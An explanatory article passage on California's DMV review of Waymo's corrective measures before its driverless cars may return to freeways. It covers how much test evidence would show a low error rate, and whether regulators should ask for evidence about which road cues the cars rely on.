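California's Department of Motor Vehicles will conduct a separate review of Waymo's corrective measures before deciding whether its driverless cars can return to the state's freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the cars' operational design domain, but the department has not said publicly how many errors it would tolerate.

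If the tolerance were one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet it. Those closures should include kinds that its engineers did not use when they wrote the new software, because the June software did not prevent the autumn incidents. Waymo's current freeway tests have specialists behind the wheel. When a specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, engineers can't observe whether it would have entered the closure, so they have to work that out, usually by simulation.

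### Whether any rule asks for understanding

California's list of requirements for the safety case does not include causal or social understanding. The UN's technical regulation sets requirements for behaviour and, according to Sidley, does not mandate any specific technology. A company could meet either set of requirements with a causal model, a very large training set or a long list of rules, if the car drove well enough.

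The closest thing to a social requirement is the comparison with a competent and careful driver, who would not overtake a patrol car that is holding back traffic. The UN working group may go further, since GlobalAutoRegs lists interactions with other road users among the topics for the group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. It also lists the assessment of end-to-end systems, in which a single network drives the car from camera images.

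Regulators have good reason to judge behaviour, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether a driving model has a causal model of the road, and a model's written reasons may have little influence on where it steers. But a safety case for a new environment has to explain why good behaviour elsewhere will carry over, and that depends on which cues the car uses. Regulators could ask for evidence about those cues without taking a position on whether the car understands anything. For example, they could require test results from altered scenes, such as a closed lane with no cones, an open lane with cones left beside it, and an officer waving traffic through a red light.
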